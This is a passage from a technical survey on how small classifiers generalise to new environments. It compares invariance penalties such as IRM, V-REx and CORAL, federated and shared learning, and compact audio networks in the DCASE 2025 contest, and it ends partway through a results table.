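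Three of the four penalties are zero for the shape rule and positive for the colour rule, but they must be weighted heavily enough to make the shape rule's total loss lower. With V-REx, for example, the colour rule has an average error of 0.15 and a variance of 0.0025, so the shape rule, with an error of 0.25, has the lower total loss only if $\lambda$ is above 40.

The CORAL penalty does not favour either rule, because half the digits are red in every environment. CORAL is better suited to sensor offsets. Suppose a sensor and a reference sensor both have no offset in one room and an offset of +1 in another. The mean of $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ then differs between the rooms by $w_1+w_2$, so the penalty on the means is zero only if $w_2=-w_1$. The classifier would use the difference between the sensors, the rule that scored 92.1% in every room in the earlier example. However, if one class is more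 common in the second room, the mean of any useful feature should differ between the rooms, and CORAL would penalise the classifier for using it.

V-REx has a similar weakness. If one room is noisier than another, even the best classifier makes more errors there. Training can then reduce the penalty by making the classifier worse in the quiet room.

### Where IRM succeeds and fails

IRM did well on the original coloured digits. A network trained with it scored 70.8% in the training environments and 66.9% in the test environment, where ERM scored 17.1% and a network trained on greyscale images scored 73.0%.

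But the comparison was unfair. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* points out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy in the test environment and ERM's settings arbitrarily. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried the same number of settings for each method and compared three ways of choosing among them. They held out each of the three environments in turn and averaged the scores, so their ERM scores are higher than 17.1%.

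| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| New samples from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| One training environment at a time, held out | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Samples from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM had a clear advantage only when the researchers chose its settings using test data that an engineer would not have. This makes sense because a penalty strong enough to suppress colour lowers accuracy in the training environments, so choosing settings by that accuracy favours a weak penalty.

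IRM can also fail for mathematical reasons. Its practical version checks only whether multiplying all the scores by one number would help, and some rules pass this check while still using the shortcut. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* gives an example where shape matches the label 90% of the time and colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in training. Let $s$ be the correlation of shape with the label (0.8 here) and $c$ that of colour. The derivative in IRM's penalty is then

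$$a^2+b^2-sa+bc\,(2sa-1).$$

If $a = 0.625$, then $2sa = 1$ and the term with $c$ disappears. The other terms cancel if $b = 0.33$. The resulting rule uses colour, but its penalty is zero in every environment, however reliable colour is, so adding similar training environments would not rule it out. IRM picks this rule because its training loss is lower than the shape-only rule's. In a test environment where colour matches only 10% of the time, its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the shape-only rule.

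All three rules in this example give the same answers and are right 90% of the time, so the harm is limited to the confidence of their scores. The problem could not appear with the original coloured digits, because under squared loss such a rule exists only if shape is right at least 85.4% of the time. When the researchers trained small networks on digit images with the new percentages, IRM and ERM had about the same test loss.

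IRM can also fail because a classifier that always gives a score of zero satisfies its condition perfectly. In a finite sample, even a good feature looks slightly more reliable in one environment than in another, so there may be no useful classifier that satisfies the condition exactly. In one calculation, shape predicted the correct label 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9% of the time in three environments, instead of exactly 75% in each, and the reliability of colour changed by similarly small amounts. The strict form of the practical method then selected the classifier that always gives zero.

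*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports that IRM with an ordinary penalty had a log loss of 0.69 on three classification tasks, in both training and testing. A model gets that loss by always giving both classes a probability of 50%. On one version of the coloured digits, this was still better than ERM's test loss of 1.44. A more careful optimisation method reduced IRM's training loss there to 0.62 but left its test loss at 0.69. The paper's modified penalty reached a test loss of 0.64, compared with 0.58 for an ideal reference model.

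Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that IRM can select the wrong classifier when there are no more training environments than unstable features. In their linear model, a classifier that uses only unstable features can then satisfy IRM's condition with a lower training loss than the right classifier. They extended their results to V-REx and similar penalties.

Even a change in how the colours relate to the labels can remove IRM's advantage. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), each label had two possible colours. IRM did no better than ERM, whether the researchers defined four environments, each with one fixed colour per label, or two that mixed the colours 60:40 and 40:60. Training on greyscale images, however, worked perfectly.

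### Comparisons on images

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods on seven image datasets in DomainBed. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test environment and repeated the whole study three times, training a total of 45,900 networks. When they chose settings using data from the training environments, average accuracy was 67.0% for ERM, 67.2% for CORAL, 66.0% for IRM and 65.5% for training for the worst environment. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules they used to choose settings.

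ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. For instance, it averaged 85.7% accuracy on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, against a published 84.5%. They credit their larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning, and add that these might improve other methods too.

The averages depend heavily on the coloured digits. When the researchers chose settings with test data, IRM averaged 69.2% and ERM 68.9%, but without the coloured digits IRM averaged 69.0% and ERM 70.7%. The coloured digits also make the rule for choosing settings seem to matter more than it does on most of the datasets. Holding out training environments to choose settings lowered ERM's average by 3.2 points, but about 2.5 of those came from the coloured digits.

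Most of these networks were large and pretrained on other images, so the results may not apply to a network that has a few thousand weights and is trained from scratch.

### Comparisons on sensors

Small networks on body-worn sensors show larger differences, but the ranking changes from dataset to dataset. Xiong, Wang and colleagues, in *Generalizable Sensor-Based Activity Recognition via Categorical Concept Invariant Learning*, used a network with two convolutional layers. Their own method, CCIL, penalises differences in how the network arrives at its answer. The score for an activity is a sum of contributions, each a feature $z_j$ times a weight $W_{jc}$. If $M_i$ is the table of all these contributions for sample $i$ and $\hat M_c$ is a running average for activity $c$, the penalty is

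$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\|M_i-\hat M_c\|^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of samples in the batch. Suppose two contributions to the score for walking are 3 and 1 for one person and 1 and 3 for another. The total is 4 both times, but CCIL penalises the difference.

| Test | ERM | CORAL | Worst-environment training | CCIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New people, DSADS | 80.3% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 90.7% |
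| New people, USC-HAD | 69.7% | 66.6% | 67.6% | 77.0% |
| New people, PAMAP2 | 77.1% | 75.2% | 76.0% | 84.5% |
| New sensor position, DSADS | 30.6% | 25.4% | 24.3% | 38.7% |

CORAL and worst-environment training gained about 5 points on one test and lost 1 to 6 on the others. CCIL gained 7 to 10 points on all four tests, but Xiong and colleagues designed it, and gains reported by a method's designers often shrink when other researchers repeat the test.

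For the HAROOD benchmark, Lu and colleagues trained 88,320 networks to compare 16 methods on six datasets. IRM and CCIL were not among the 16. The earlier activity recognition papers that introduced LAG and DDLearn reported leading results, but in HAROOD the two methods ranked 12th and 15th with a small convolutional network. Lu and colleagues suggest that their changes to fit every method into one codebase may be partly responsible.

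No method was best in every test. CORAL was best for new people on DSADS, and plain ERM was best for new sensor positions. Rankings also depended on the architecture. ERM++, a refined version of ERM, ranked first with convolutional networks but 14th with Transformers. LAG and ANDMask ranked 12th and 14th with convolutional networks but in the top three with Transformers. Using test data to choose settings raised accuracy by nearly 2 points, about as much as many of the differences between methods.

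A method may rank low because it was not tested with settings that suit it. Lu and colleagues tried only 20 combinations of settings for each method. One method scored 21% to 29% on a six-gesture task where ERM scored 66% to 72%, and they suspect that their search missed its good settings.

The same gesture task, which uses electrical signals from muscles, offers a direct comparison of penalties on convolutional networks of three sizes.

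| Method | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.2% | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| CORAL | 70.5% | 72.8% | 72.6% |
| V-REx | 71.1% | 72.6% | 61.6% |
| Worst-environment training | 68.1% | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| Fish | 77.5% | 76.9% | 76.0% |
| Fishr | 74.9% | 76.7% | 76.0% |

Fish and Fishr beat ERM at every network size, with the largest gain on the small network. They also led ERM by 2 to 6 points when Lu and colleagues varied the window length, the number of readings the network receives at once. V-REx was much less reliable, 13 points behind ERM with windows of 100 readings and half a point ahead with windows of 500. These results come from one dataset and have no margins of error, but they make gradient matching the most promising of these methods for small sensors. Lu and colleagues recommend CORAL, Fish and Fishr when consistency matters.

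Specialised methods also offer only marginal gains over ERM when tasks combine signals such as video and sound, according to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares ERM with eight specialised methods, using 7,402 networks trained on 95 tasks. On sentiment analysis, the best method beat ERM by one point.

That conclusion seems too strong for their test on electric motors. A small network with four convolutional layers diagnosed faults from vibration and sound under a new operating condition. The best method, MOOSA, averaged 78.2%, compared with 69.9% for ERM. It beat ERM under all four held-out conditions and was the best method under three. MOOSA trains the network on extra tasks, such as predicting one signal from the other, so its success is not evidence for invariance penalties. A method that trains the network to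 remove information about the environment from its features gained only one point. Networks trained on data from the new condition scored 99.9%, so MOOSA recovered only about 8 of the 30 points that ERM lost.

### Removing weights that disagree

Pruning removes weights from a trained network, usually to save memory. Sazdar and colleagues also use it to improve generalisation. They compute each weight's gradient in every training environment and compare the signs. If increasing a weight would reduce the loss in one environment but raise it in another, they treat the weight as specific to an environment and make it more likely to be removed. Training adjusts each weight's probability of being kept, and at the end the method deletes every weight whose probability is below 50%.

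On five image benchmarks, networks with 40% of their weights removed did better in new environments than the full networks. With 80% removed, they kept more than 98% of the full networks' accuracy. The second result may be more useful for a device with 128 kB of memory. The memory saving is less than 80%, though, because the method deletes weights individually, so the device must also store the positions of the remaining weights. It also needs software that can skip the deleted weights, or the network will not run any faster.

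The sign test can give useful information only away from the minimum of the pooled loss, for instance while random deletions are disturbing the network. At the exact minimum, the gradients for each weight add up to zero across equally weighted environments. With two environments, they therefore have opposite signs for every weight, unless both are zero. In the two-feature example, the test would then flag shape as well as colour. ANDMask, which applies a similar sign test to the updates during training, was the method that ranked 14th in HAROOD with convolutional networks and in the top three with Transformers.

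### Whether the benchmarks are to blame

Defenders of invariance penalties reply that most benchmarks lack the shifts these methods address. Arjovsky and colleagues had already argued that when people label photographs by looking at them, the relation between image and label is often stable, so ERM has a good chance of succeeding. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about the standard image benchmarks, where one classifier can work well in every environment. In DomainBed, the relation between image and label changes between environments only for the coloured digits.

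The reply is sound in theory. If the relation between input and label is the same in every environment, the classifier that uses the whole input already satisfies IRM's condition, so the penalty does not change it.

A penalty can also help when a disturbance grows beyond its training range. *Anchor PCA* (Seiter, Fries and colleagues, 2026) shows this for principal component analysis, which compresses many measurements into a few combinations. Its penalty favours combinations that matter in every environment. In a constructed example, a moderate penalty raised the average reconstruction error in the training environments from 93.3 to 98.5, but lowered the error from 243.3 to 163.4 when the environment-specific variation grew. The strictest penalty did worse than the moderate one in both cases (113.8 and 172.5).

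If the defenders are right, the penalties should win wherever the relation does change. The evidence is mixed. IRM won on the coloured digits only with settings chosen on test data. Moving a sensor to another part of the body should greatly change the relation between signal and activity, yet CORAL and worst-environment training did worse than ERM there, and ERM came first in HAROOD's version of the test. The gains from Fish and Fishr on muscle signals fit the defenders' account better, though nobody has shown that they come from dropping shortcuts.

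The record is mixed partly because a penalty helps only under fairly narrow conditions. Suppose two identical sensors agree in one training room, but sensor 1 has an offset of +1 in a second. Ordinary training on both rooms already puts all the weight on sensor 2, because that gives 97.7% accuracy in each room and any other weighting gives less, so no penalty is needed. A penalty can help only if the shortcut improves pooled accuracy, as colour does, and varies enough between the training environments for the penalty to detect it. A stable feature must also be available to replace the shortcut. A single sensor whose offset changes provides no such feature, so the classifier needs information about its room instead.

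## Do learners generalise better when they share what they know?

Sharing clearly helps when a peer has already learned the task or environment that a learner faces. When the environment is new to all of them, most of the benefit seems to come from the extra variety of data, and elaborate ways of sharing seldom add more than a few percentage points of accuracy. On the 36-month gas recordings, one network trained on all earlier batches averaged 86.9% accuracy on the next batch, while a vote of separate networks, each trained on one earlier batch, averaged 84.0%.

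A learner here means any classifier with its own training data, such as a gas detector in one factory. Lifelong learning means that a model learns one task after another. In *Multi-Agent Distributed Lifelong Learning for Collective Knowledge Acquisition*, Rostami, Kolouri and colleagues extended it from a single agent to a network of agents. In *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024) imagine many separate units that keep learning and share what they have learned.

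### Data, weights, predictions or modules

The simplest way for learners to share what they know is to pool their data. Each sends its labelled samples to one place, where one classifier is trained on all of them with ERM.

Hospitals and companies often cannot hand over their data. They can use federated averaging instead, which Palakkadavath, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Domain Generalization with Latent Space Inversion*, set out in four steps:

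1. Each client (a learner with its own data) trains the network on that data and sends the weights $\theta_c$ to a server.
2. The server averages the weights.
3. The server sends the average back to every client.
4. Each client starts from the average and trains again.

The steps repeat until the shared network stops changing. The average usually counts each client by its number of samples $n_c$, out of $n$ in total:

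$$\theta = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{n}\,\theta_c.$$

If each client takes only one gradient step of size $\eta$ per round, the new average is $\theta - \eta\sum_c \frac{n_c}{n}\nabla R^c(\theta)$, which is the step ERM would take on the pooled data. Federated averaging is therefore a way of doing ERM without moving the data, and it can learn the same shortcuts. Clients normally take many steps per round to reduce communication, and their weights drift apart if their data differ.

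Learners can also share only their predictions and keep their data and model weights to themselves. In a weighted vote, learner $i$ gives each class a score $f_i(x)$, and the group picks the class with the highest total $\sum_i \beta_i f_i(x)$, where $\beta_i$ is the learner's weight in the vote.

Distillation turns such a group into a single classifier. The group assigns each unlabelled reading a probability $q_j$ for every class $j$, and a student with probabilities $p_j$ learns to match them by minimising $-\sum_j q_j \log p_j$. Ren, Gan and Yu (2026), in *FedUDG*, compute $q$ from the geometric mean of three predictions, rescaled to add up to 1. If the predictions give ethanol probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, and acetone is the only alternative, the ordinary average for ethanol is 0.60 but the rescaled geometric mean is 0.48, so the one very low probability changes the answer to acetone.

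The remaining option is to exchange parts of a network. *Distributed Continual Learning* (2024) describes modular learning as a way to organise knowledge into reusable components that agents can share. Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning*, gave every agent the same image network, with 22.9 million fixed parameters, which turns a picture into 2,048 numbers. For each task, an agent trains only a head, a single layer that maps those numbers to classes. It sends the head to the other agents along with a summary of the task's inputs, which consists of 25 normal distributions fitted to them. The other agents store both. For a new input $x$, an agent calculates how likely it is to belong to each stored distribution $m$:

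$$P(m, x) = \frac{\phi_m\,\mathcal{N}(x\mid\mu_m,\Sigma_m)}{\sum_n \phi_n\,\mathcal{N}(x\mid\mu_n,\Sigma_n)},$$

where $\phi_m$ is the distribution's share of its task's data. The agent then uses the head that came with the most likely distribution. Another version of the rule picks the task whose class mean $\mu_c$ is closest to $x$, measured by $(x-\mu_c)^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_c)$. This distance gives less weight to directions in which the data vary a lot.

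### What gets lost when learners train apart

Some facts about a sensor can be learned only by training on data from several rooms together. Suppose two sensors agree exactly in room 1, but sensor 1 reads 1 unit too high in room 2 and 3 units too high in a new room. The learners in rooms 1 and 2 both happen to use the average of the two sensors, with thresholds of 1 and 1.5 respectively. Each is 97.7% accurate in its own room.

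| What they exchange | Accuracy in the new room |
|---|---|
| Data | 97.7% |
| Weights, averaged once after training | 65.4% |
| Weights, averaged over many rounds | approaches 97.7% |
| Predictions, by weighted vote | 75.0% |
| Modules, with a rule that picks the closest room | 75.0% |

Pooled training puts all the weight on sensor 2, as in the earlier example with the same two rooms. Repeated averaging ends with the same weights, at least with squared loss, because each round moves some weight from sensor 1 to sensor 2. The vote and the modules cannot reveal that sensor 2 is more reliable. If each learner's vote is weighted by its accuracy in room 2, the learner from room 2 decides every case, and its threshold is too low for the new room. The picking rule selects the same learner, because a gap of 3 between the sensors is closer to 1 than to 0. A student distilled from the vote would at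 best match its 75.0% accuracy.

Pooling lowers accuracy when no single rule suits every room. In the earlier example with one sensor and rooms at offsets 0 and +2, the best shared threshold scored 75.0% and separate thresholds scored 97.7%. Modules could match the higher score only if the device picked the right one. It cannot do this from a single reading, because a rule that uses one reading both to pick a module and to classify is itself a fixed classifier, which cannot average more than 75.0% over the two rooms. The mean of many readings would identify the room, provided the two classes stay equally common.

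### Pooling and voting on the gas recordings

Warner and colleagues compared pooling with voting on the gas recordings. To classify batch $T$ by vote, they trained one classifier on each earlier batch and gave each classifier's vote a weight equal to its accuracy on batch $T-1$. They assumed that batch $T$ would resemble batch $T-1$ more than any other. The classifier trained on batch $T-1$ is scored on its own training data, so its weight should be close to 1.

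They ran one vote with neural networks and one with support vector machines. They also tested a network with context. Before this network classifies a reading, its recurrent part goes through the earlier batches in order, processing labelled samples of every gas from each, and condenses them into ten numbers that the classifier uses as extra inputs.

| Test batch | One pooled network | Vote of networks | Vote of support vector machines | Network with context |
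|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88.1% | 92.1% | 69.8% | 88.2% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 90.4% | 77.7% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 97.4% | 97.9% | 63.1% | 97.5% |
| 6 | 95.9% | 90.3% | 90.0% | 94.7% |
| 7 | 79.2% | 77.7% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 8 | 83.9% | 67.9% | 93.4% | 86.4% |
| 9 | 89.6% | 86.4% | 79.4% | 93.9% |
| 10 | 73.7% | 69.3% | 55.1% | 76.3% |
| Mean | 86.9% | 84.0% | 76.4% | 88.2% |

The fair comparison is between the pooled network and the vote of networks, because the other vote also uses a different type of classifier. The pooled network leads by 2.9 points, but most of that lead comes from batch 8. Over the other seven batches it leads by only 1.0 point, which is modest evidence for pooling.

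The weighting assumes that the next batch will resemble the last one. In the earlier one-sensor example, the first room has an offset of 0 and the second has an offset of +1. The single-room thresholds are 1 and 2, and the pooled threshold is 1.5. The learner from the second room has the larger weight, so it decides the vote.

| Offset in the next room | Pooled | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| +1.2 | 86.3% | 96.9% |
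| +0.5 | 97.7% | 92.0% |
| −0.2 | 86.3% | 67.2% |

The vote wins if the sensor stays near its latest state, and loses if it returns to an earlier one.

The number of networks probably matters as well. The vote of networks did better than pooling on batches 3, 4 and 5, when it had two to four members, but by batch 10 it had nine. If the newest network has a weight of 1 and the other eight have weights of 0.5, the outdated networks together have four times the weight of the current one. Even a network that only guesses among the five gases keeps a weight of about 0.2.

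Neither explanation accounts for batch 8, where one vote scored 67.9% and the other 93.4% with the same weighting rule. The gap may arise because the vote of networks adds up raw scores, which can become very large on readings far from a network's training data. An outdated network could then outweigh the rest. An engineer could not have known in advance which vote to trust on that batch.

The network with context had the highest mean. It beat the pooled network by 2.5 to 4.3 points on each of the last four batches, where it had the longest history, but trailed it by 1.2 points on batch 6. Pooling discards the order of the batches, and that order shows which way the sensors are drifting.

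### Learning what a peer already knows

Many studies of shared learning test only whether one learner can pick up what another has already learned. Ge and colleagues tested this with 102 image tasks and 5,033 classes. After the exchange, every agent could handle every task without being told which task a test picture came from. Average accuracy was 67.4% to 72.1%, depending on the version of the method, compared with 56.2% for the best of eight earlier methods. The rule for picking a picture's task was right 85% to 87% of the time. Since the heads never change after sharing, adding tasks can lower accuracy on old ones only by making this rule pick the wrong task more often.

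The test pictures came from the same datasets as the training pictures, so the experiment shows that agents can pass on skills, but not that the skills work in new environments. In a smaller experiment that went a little further, an agent learning a new class started from the weights of a similar class that it or a peer already knew. With three training pictures per class, this raised accuracy from 52% to 71% on indoor scenes and from 30% to 43% on food, but left it at 60% on office products. With all the training pictures, the gain was at most 3 points. Ge and colleagues picked pairs of tasks with related classes, and the agent still needed labels for the new task.

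In *Distributed Multi-Agent Lifelong Learning*, Tarale, Rietman and Siegelmann (2025) replaced the labels with answers from peers. One agent had to learn new classes of pictures from unlabelled samples, while 19 others could each recognise 5 to 10 classes with 75% to 85% accuracy. When the learner's confidence about a picture was low, it queried the others, and only peers with high confidence replied. The learner discarded an answer if another responding peer with stored examples of that class disagreed. From the remaining answers, it chose the one given with the highest average confidence.

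Filtering raised the share of accepted answers that were correct from 55.2% to 83.9%. The learner reached 31.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, compared with 29.2% for a lone learner given correct labels for everything. Tarale and colleagues suggest that the partly wrong labels did better because wrong answers often name a similar class, which gives the learner a head start on classes it meets later. The 28.7-point improvement from filtering added only 1.6 points to the learner's final accuracy, and on a second dataset the filter that let through more mistakes produced the better learner.

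This scheme can fail when the peers share a bias. If they had all trained in rooms with no offset, they would all classify A as B with high confidence in a room at +2. The filter relies on disagreement, so it would accept the wrong answer. Peers are most useful as a check on each other when they trained under different conditions.

### A robot that keeps its old classifiers

A learner can also save what it knows for its own later use. *Continual Growth of Autonomous Robots through Independent and Parallel Large-Small Model Collaboration* (Su, 2026) describes a simulated inspection robot that makes a yes-or-no decision about each object. The robot starts with a rule based on colour and can choose among 128 ways of measuring, which differ in distance, lighting, rotation, touch and type of signal. A large language model suggests measurements to try. The robot then trains a logistic regression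 on colour and the new signal, using labels that arrive after a delay.

The robot adopts a new classifier only if it is at least 75% accurate, and at least 10 percentage points better than colour alone, on each of two separate sets of 12 cases. A classifier that guessed at random would reach 75% on both sets about once in 190 attempts. If an adopted classifier starts to fail, the robot suspends it but keeps its weights, and can bring it back after testing it on fresh cases.

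In the first simulation, the useful measurement changed from colour to an optical signal, then to touch, then back to the optical signal. In tests with learning switched off, the robot was 70.1% accurate. A version that mixed evidence from before and after each change never adopted a new classifier and scored 58.1%.

| Useful measurement | Colour rule | Stored optical classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Optical, first time | 46.4% | 91.7% |
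| Touch | 47.2% | 45.8% |
| Optical, second time | 49.2% | 92.9% |

These figures cover only the cases where the robot used a stored classifier. One classifier, suspended in episode 167, was reinstated in episode 255 with its original weights. Keeping it helped because the old conditions came back. In the touch phase, which was new, the stored classifiers were no better than guessing, and the robot never used an informative measurement as its main one.

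The second simulation introduced four families of objects one after another, each with its own informative measurement. A robot that could only use colour mastered one family and averaged 57.8% accuracy across all four. With the language model's suggestions it mastered two and averaged 69.0%, and with random suggestions instead it mastered three and averaged 79.4%.

The language model proposed a suitable measurement for one of the missed families at the start, but the robot tried it on only six objects of that family and never gathered enough evidence to train a classifier. The robot with random suggestions also made 27% more measurements. Su ran each version only once, so the ranking could change with another run, but the result gives no reason to prefer the language model for a search over 128 options.

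The language model could also look up another robot's measurement history. Su treats this history as a suggestion that has to pass the same local tests, a sensible precaution for any shared classifier.

### Environments that are new to everyone

Federated domain generalisation trains on several clients and tests on one that took no part in training. Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithms for Federated Domain Generalization*, compared 14 methods on seven image and text datasets, usually with 100 clients. They also varied how much the clients differed, from all having the same mixture of environments to being as different as the data allowed.

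Plain federated averaging was hard to beat, but it sometimes did much worse than training on pooled data. On wildlife photographs from camera traps absent from training, pooled training scored 34%. Federated averaging scored 30% when the clients had the same mixture of cameras and 20% when no two clients shared a camera. On PACS, the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, federated averaging scored 95% and pooled training 94%. In another test on smaller datasets, accuracy fell from 90% to as low as 10% as the number of clients rose from 1 to 200.

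Accuracy fell more for invariance methods when the data was split among clients. Fish, the gradient-matching method that did well on muscle signals, scored 94% on PACS with pooled data, 65% with 100 similar clients and 35% when the clients differed more. Bai and colleagues applied these methods inside each client, where there is little data to compare across environments. If a client has only one environment, the method reduces to ordinary federated training.

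Whether a method beats plain averaging can depend on what the test contains. Scaffold corrects for differences between the clients' updates. With the most dissimilar clients, it scored 80% on a dataset of faces, while plain averaging scored 45%. But that test used subgroups of people who were already in the training data. On the wildlife photographs, with new cameras, Scaffold scored 18% and plain averaging 20%.

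Papers on newer methods report larger gains. Palakkadavath and colleagues try to make the clients' internal features alike without exchanging data. Their server uses each client's last layer to generate artificial features, and trains a translator that makes one client's features look like another's. Each client then trains with a penalty on the difference between its own features and their translations. When averaging the clients' weights, the method also gives more influence to those that most affect a client's outputs.

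The method scored 88.2% on unseen PACS clients, against 82.3% for federated averaging in the comparison table. When the researchers removed only their two additions, accuracy was still 86.8%, so the new ideas account for just 1.4 points of the 5.9-point lead. The earlier results used for comparison are also in doubt. One rival method had a published accuracy of 87.9% on PACS and 71.0% on pictures of household and office objects, but scored 80.7% and 57.5% when the researchers ran its original code.

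The shared network was far more accurate on PACS data from clients that had taken part in training, scoring 95.6% to 99.8%. Reporting only those figures would have hidden the drop in accuracy on clients that had not taken part.

| Study | Unseen clients | Plain federated averaging | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | PACS, most dissimilar clients | 95% | 94% |
| Bai and colleagues | Wildlife, most dissimilar clients | 20% | 18% |
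| Palakkadavath and colleagues | PACS | 86.8% | 88.2% |
| Palakkadavath and colleagues | Household and office objects | 69.7% | 70.3% |
| Ren and colleagues | PACS, with extra unlabelled clients | 82.2% | 86.6% |

The PACS scores are not comparable between studies because the studies used different splits and networks. All of these tasks involve images, and Palakkadavath and colleagues' network has about 3,000 times as many parameters as the gas classifier.

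### When extra clients do harm

The 86.6% in the last row comes from a setting where only some clients have labels. Ren and colleagues trained on three labelled clients from PACS and six unlabelled ones from another image collection. Federated averaging over the labelled clients alone scored 82.2% on the held-out style. Four earlier methods that also used the unlabelled clients scored between 78.4% and 81.1%, worse than leaving those clients out. With 12 labelled and 24 unlabelled clients, the four methods fell to between 67.2% and 76.7%.

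These methods probably fail because they train on their own predictions. Doing so also failed on the gas recordings when most of the predictions were wrong. Here, averaging spreads one client's mistakes to all the others. Even correct predictions can reinforce features that work only for that client.

FedUDG has several safeguards against this. It keeps a second classifier that only the labelled clients may update. It accepts a guess only if both classifiers agree with high confidence and the main one gives the same answer for a slightly altered copy of the picture. It also limits the unlabelled clients to half the weight in the average. About 91% of the guesses it accepted were right, and including the unlabelled clients improved the system's result by 3.4 points.

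How much this approach helps seems to depend on whether the additional unlabelled clients bring new environments. In the PACS experiments, these clients came from a different collection, and FedUDG beat the best rival by 2.4 to 3.5 points. In two other sets of experiments, they came from the same environments as the labelled clients, and FedUDG's results ranged from 0.2 points below the best rival to 1.5 points above it. In five of the six comparisons in those two sets, the best rival used no unlabelled data. This agrees with the earlier evidence on training data, where more samples from familiar places helped less than samples from new ones.

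### The cost of communication and privacy

Federated learning usually involves networks so large that sending them takes a lot of bandwidth. With Palakkadavath and colleagues' method, each client sends about 492 million parameters over 20 rounds, or roughly 2 GB at four bytes each. Two competing methods need more rounds and send 945 million and 2.4 billion parameters.

For a small classifier, saving bandwidth is hardly a reason to avoid pooling the data. The 7,575 parameters of the gas network take up about 30 kB, so 100 rounds of averaging transfer 3 MB in each direction. The complete gas dataset is only about 7 MB, so sending it once uses about as much bandwidth as sending the network back and forth.

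Memory on the device is a tighter limit. The nine networks that vote on batch 10 need about 270 kB at full precision, more than twice the 128 kB that the sound-recognition contest allowed. Distilling them into one network would solve this. The modules of Ge and colleagues take 0.8 to 1.8 MB per task, and the summary that the picking rule uses takes up about half of the smallest version. A head for five gases would need only 105 parameters in a gas network with 20 units in its last hidden layer.

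Privacy is a better reason to keep data on each client, but federated averaging does not guarantee it, because a server may be able to reconstruct training samples from the weights it receives. Ren and colleagues tested a version of FedUDG with differential privacy, which limits how much any one sample can influence what a client sends by capping the sample's effect on the gradient and adding random noise. Accuracy on unseen PACS clients fell from 86.6% to 56.7% with the least noise they tried, and to 24.5% with the most.

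## Do small models generalise worse than large ones?

Small models are often less accurate than large ones, but there is little evidence that they lose more accuracy in a new environment because they are small. In a sound-recognition contest, the winning network beat the organisers' network by 8 points with the same number of parameters. On data from body-worn sensors, a logistic regression with fewer than 1,000 parameters did better than deep networks on unfamiliar people and datasets. Models pretrained on large collections of other data may have an advantage, but if those collections overlap with the test data, the advantage is hard to measure.

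### Networks under 128 kB on unfamiliar microphones

Every entry in the DCASE 2025 contest had to fit into 128 kB, and the test included recording devices absent from the training data. The one-second clips come from ten kinds of place in 12 European cities. According to DCASE, four devices recorded at the same time: a high-quality recorder (device A), a Samsung phone, an iPhone and a GoPro camera. The organisers simulated ten more devices, S1 to S10, by altering device A's recordings to imitate other microphones. The training set has 25,520 clips from device A and about 1,900 from each of the two phones and S1, S2 and S3.

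Before any device-specific tuning, Schmid and colleagues' 61,148-parameter baseline averages 53.1% accuracy on the six training devices and 46.0% on three devices not used in training, S4 to S6. Part of this 7-point gap arises because the training devices include device A, on which the network scores 62.8%. The drop is 3.6 points if only simulated devices are compared, because the three in the training set, S1 to S3, average 49.6%.

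Karasin, Olariu and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Specific External Data Pre-Training and Device-Aware Distillation*, describe the winning system, which four students built for a university course. They kept the baseline's architecture and changed how they trained it. Most of the training signal came from distillation, using the averaged outputs of three teachers: a large audio model called BEATs and two convolutional networks. If $z_S$ and $z_T$ are the scores that the student and the teachers give to the ten places, the student minimises

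$$\lambda L_{\text{label}} + (1-\lambda)\,\tau^2 D\big(\sigma(z_S/\tau),\,\sigma(z_T/\tau)\big).$$

$L_{\text{label}}$ is the ordinary loss on the true label, $\sigma$ turns scores into probabilities, and $D$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The students were trained with $\lambda = 0.02$, which puts nearly all the weight on imitation.

The distillation used a temperature $\tau$ of 2, which makes the teacher's probabilities less extreme. Suppose a teacher gives "park", "public square" and "tram" scores of 4, 2 and 0. The probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2% at a temperature of 1, but 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 2. Unlike a single label, these probabilities give the student information about which places sound alike.

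The team also altered many of device A's training clips to imitate 66 other microphones, and pretrained the network on CochlScene, a collection of 76,115 clips from 13 kinds of place, mostly in South Korea. This pretraining raised the small network's accuracy by 3.4 points and a convolutional teacher's by 6.1. It added only 0.2 points for a large model called PaSST and lowered the accuracy of BEATs by 2.7. This may be because PaSST and BEATs had already trained on AudioSet, which has more than two million clips.

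Finally, the students made a copy of the network for each of the six training devices and trained it further on that device's clips. Average accuracy on those devices rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, with gains ranging from 0.4 points on S2 to 4.3 on device A. These gains are probably too high, because the students chose when to stop training by accuracy on the same test clips, as the rules allowed. Compared with always using the last training step, this choice added 3.3 points on those clips, but only 1.3 on the final evaluation recordings and 0.1 on the evaluation recordings from unknown devices.

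The final evaluation used five unknown devices: the GoPro and four simulated devices, S7 to S10. The table uses the device results that DCASE (2025) published and averages those for the simulated devices.

| System | Known devices | Unknown, simulated | Unknown, GoPro | All unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
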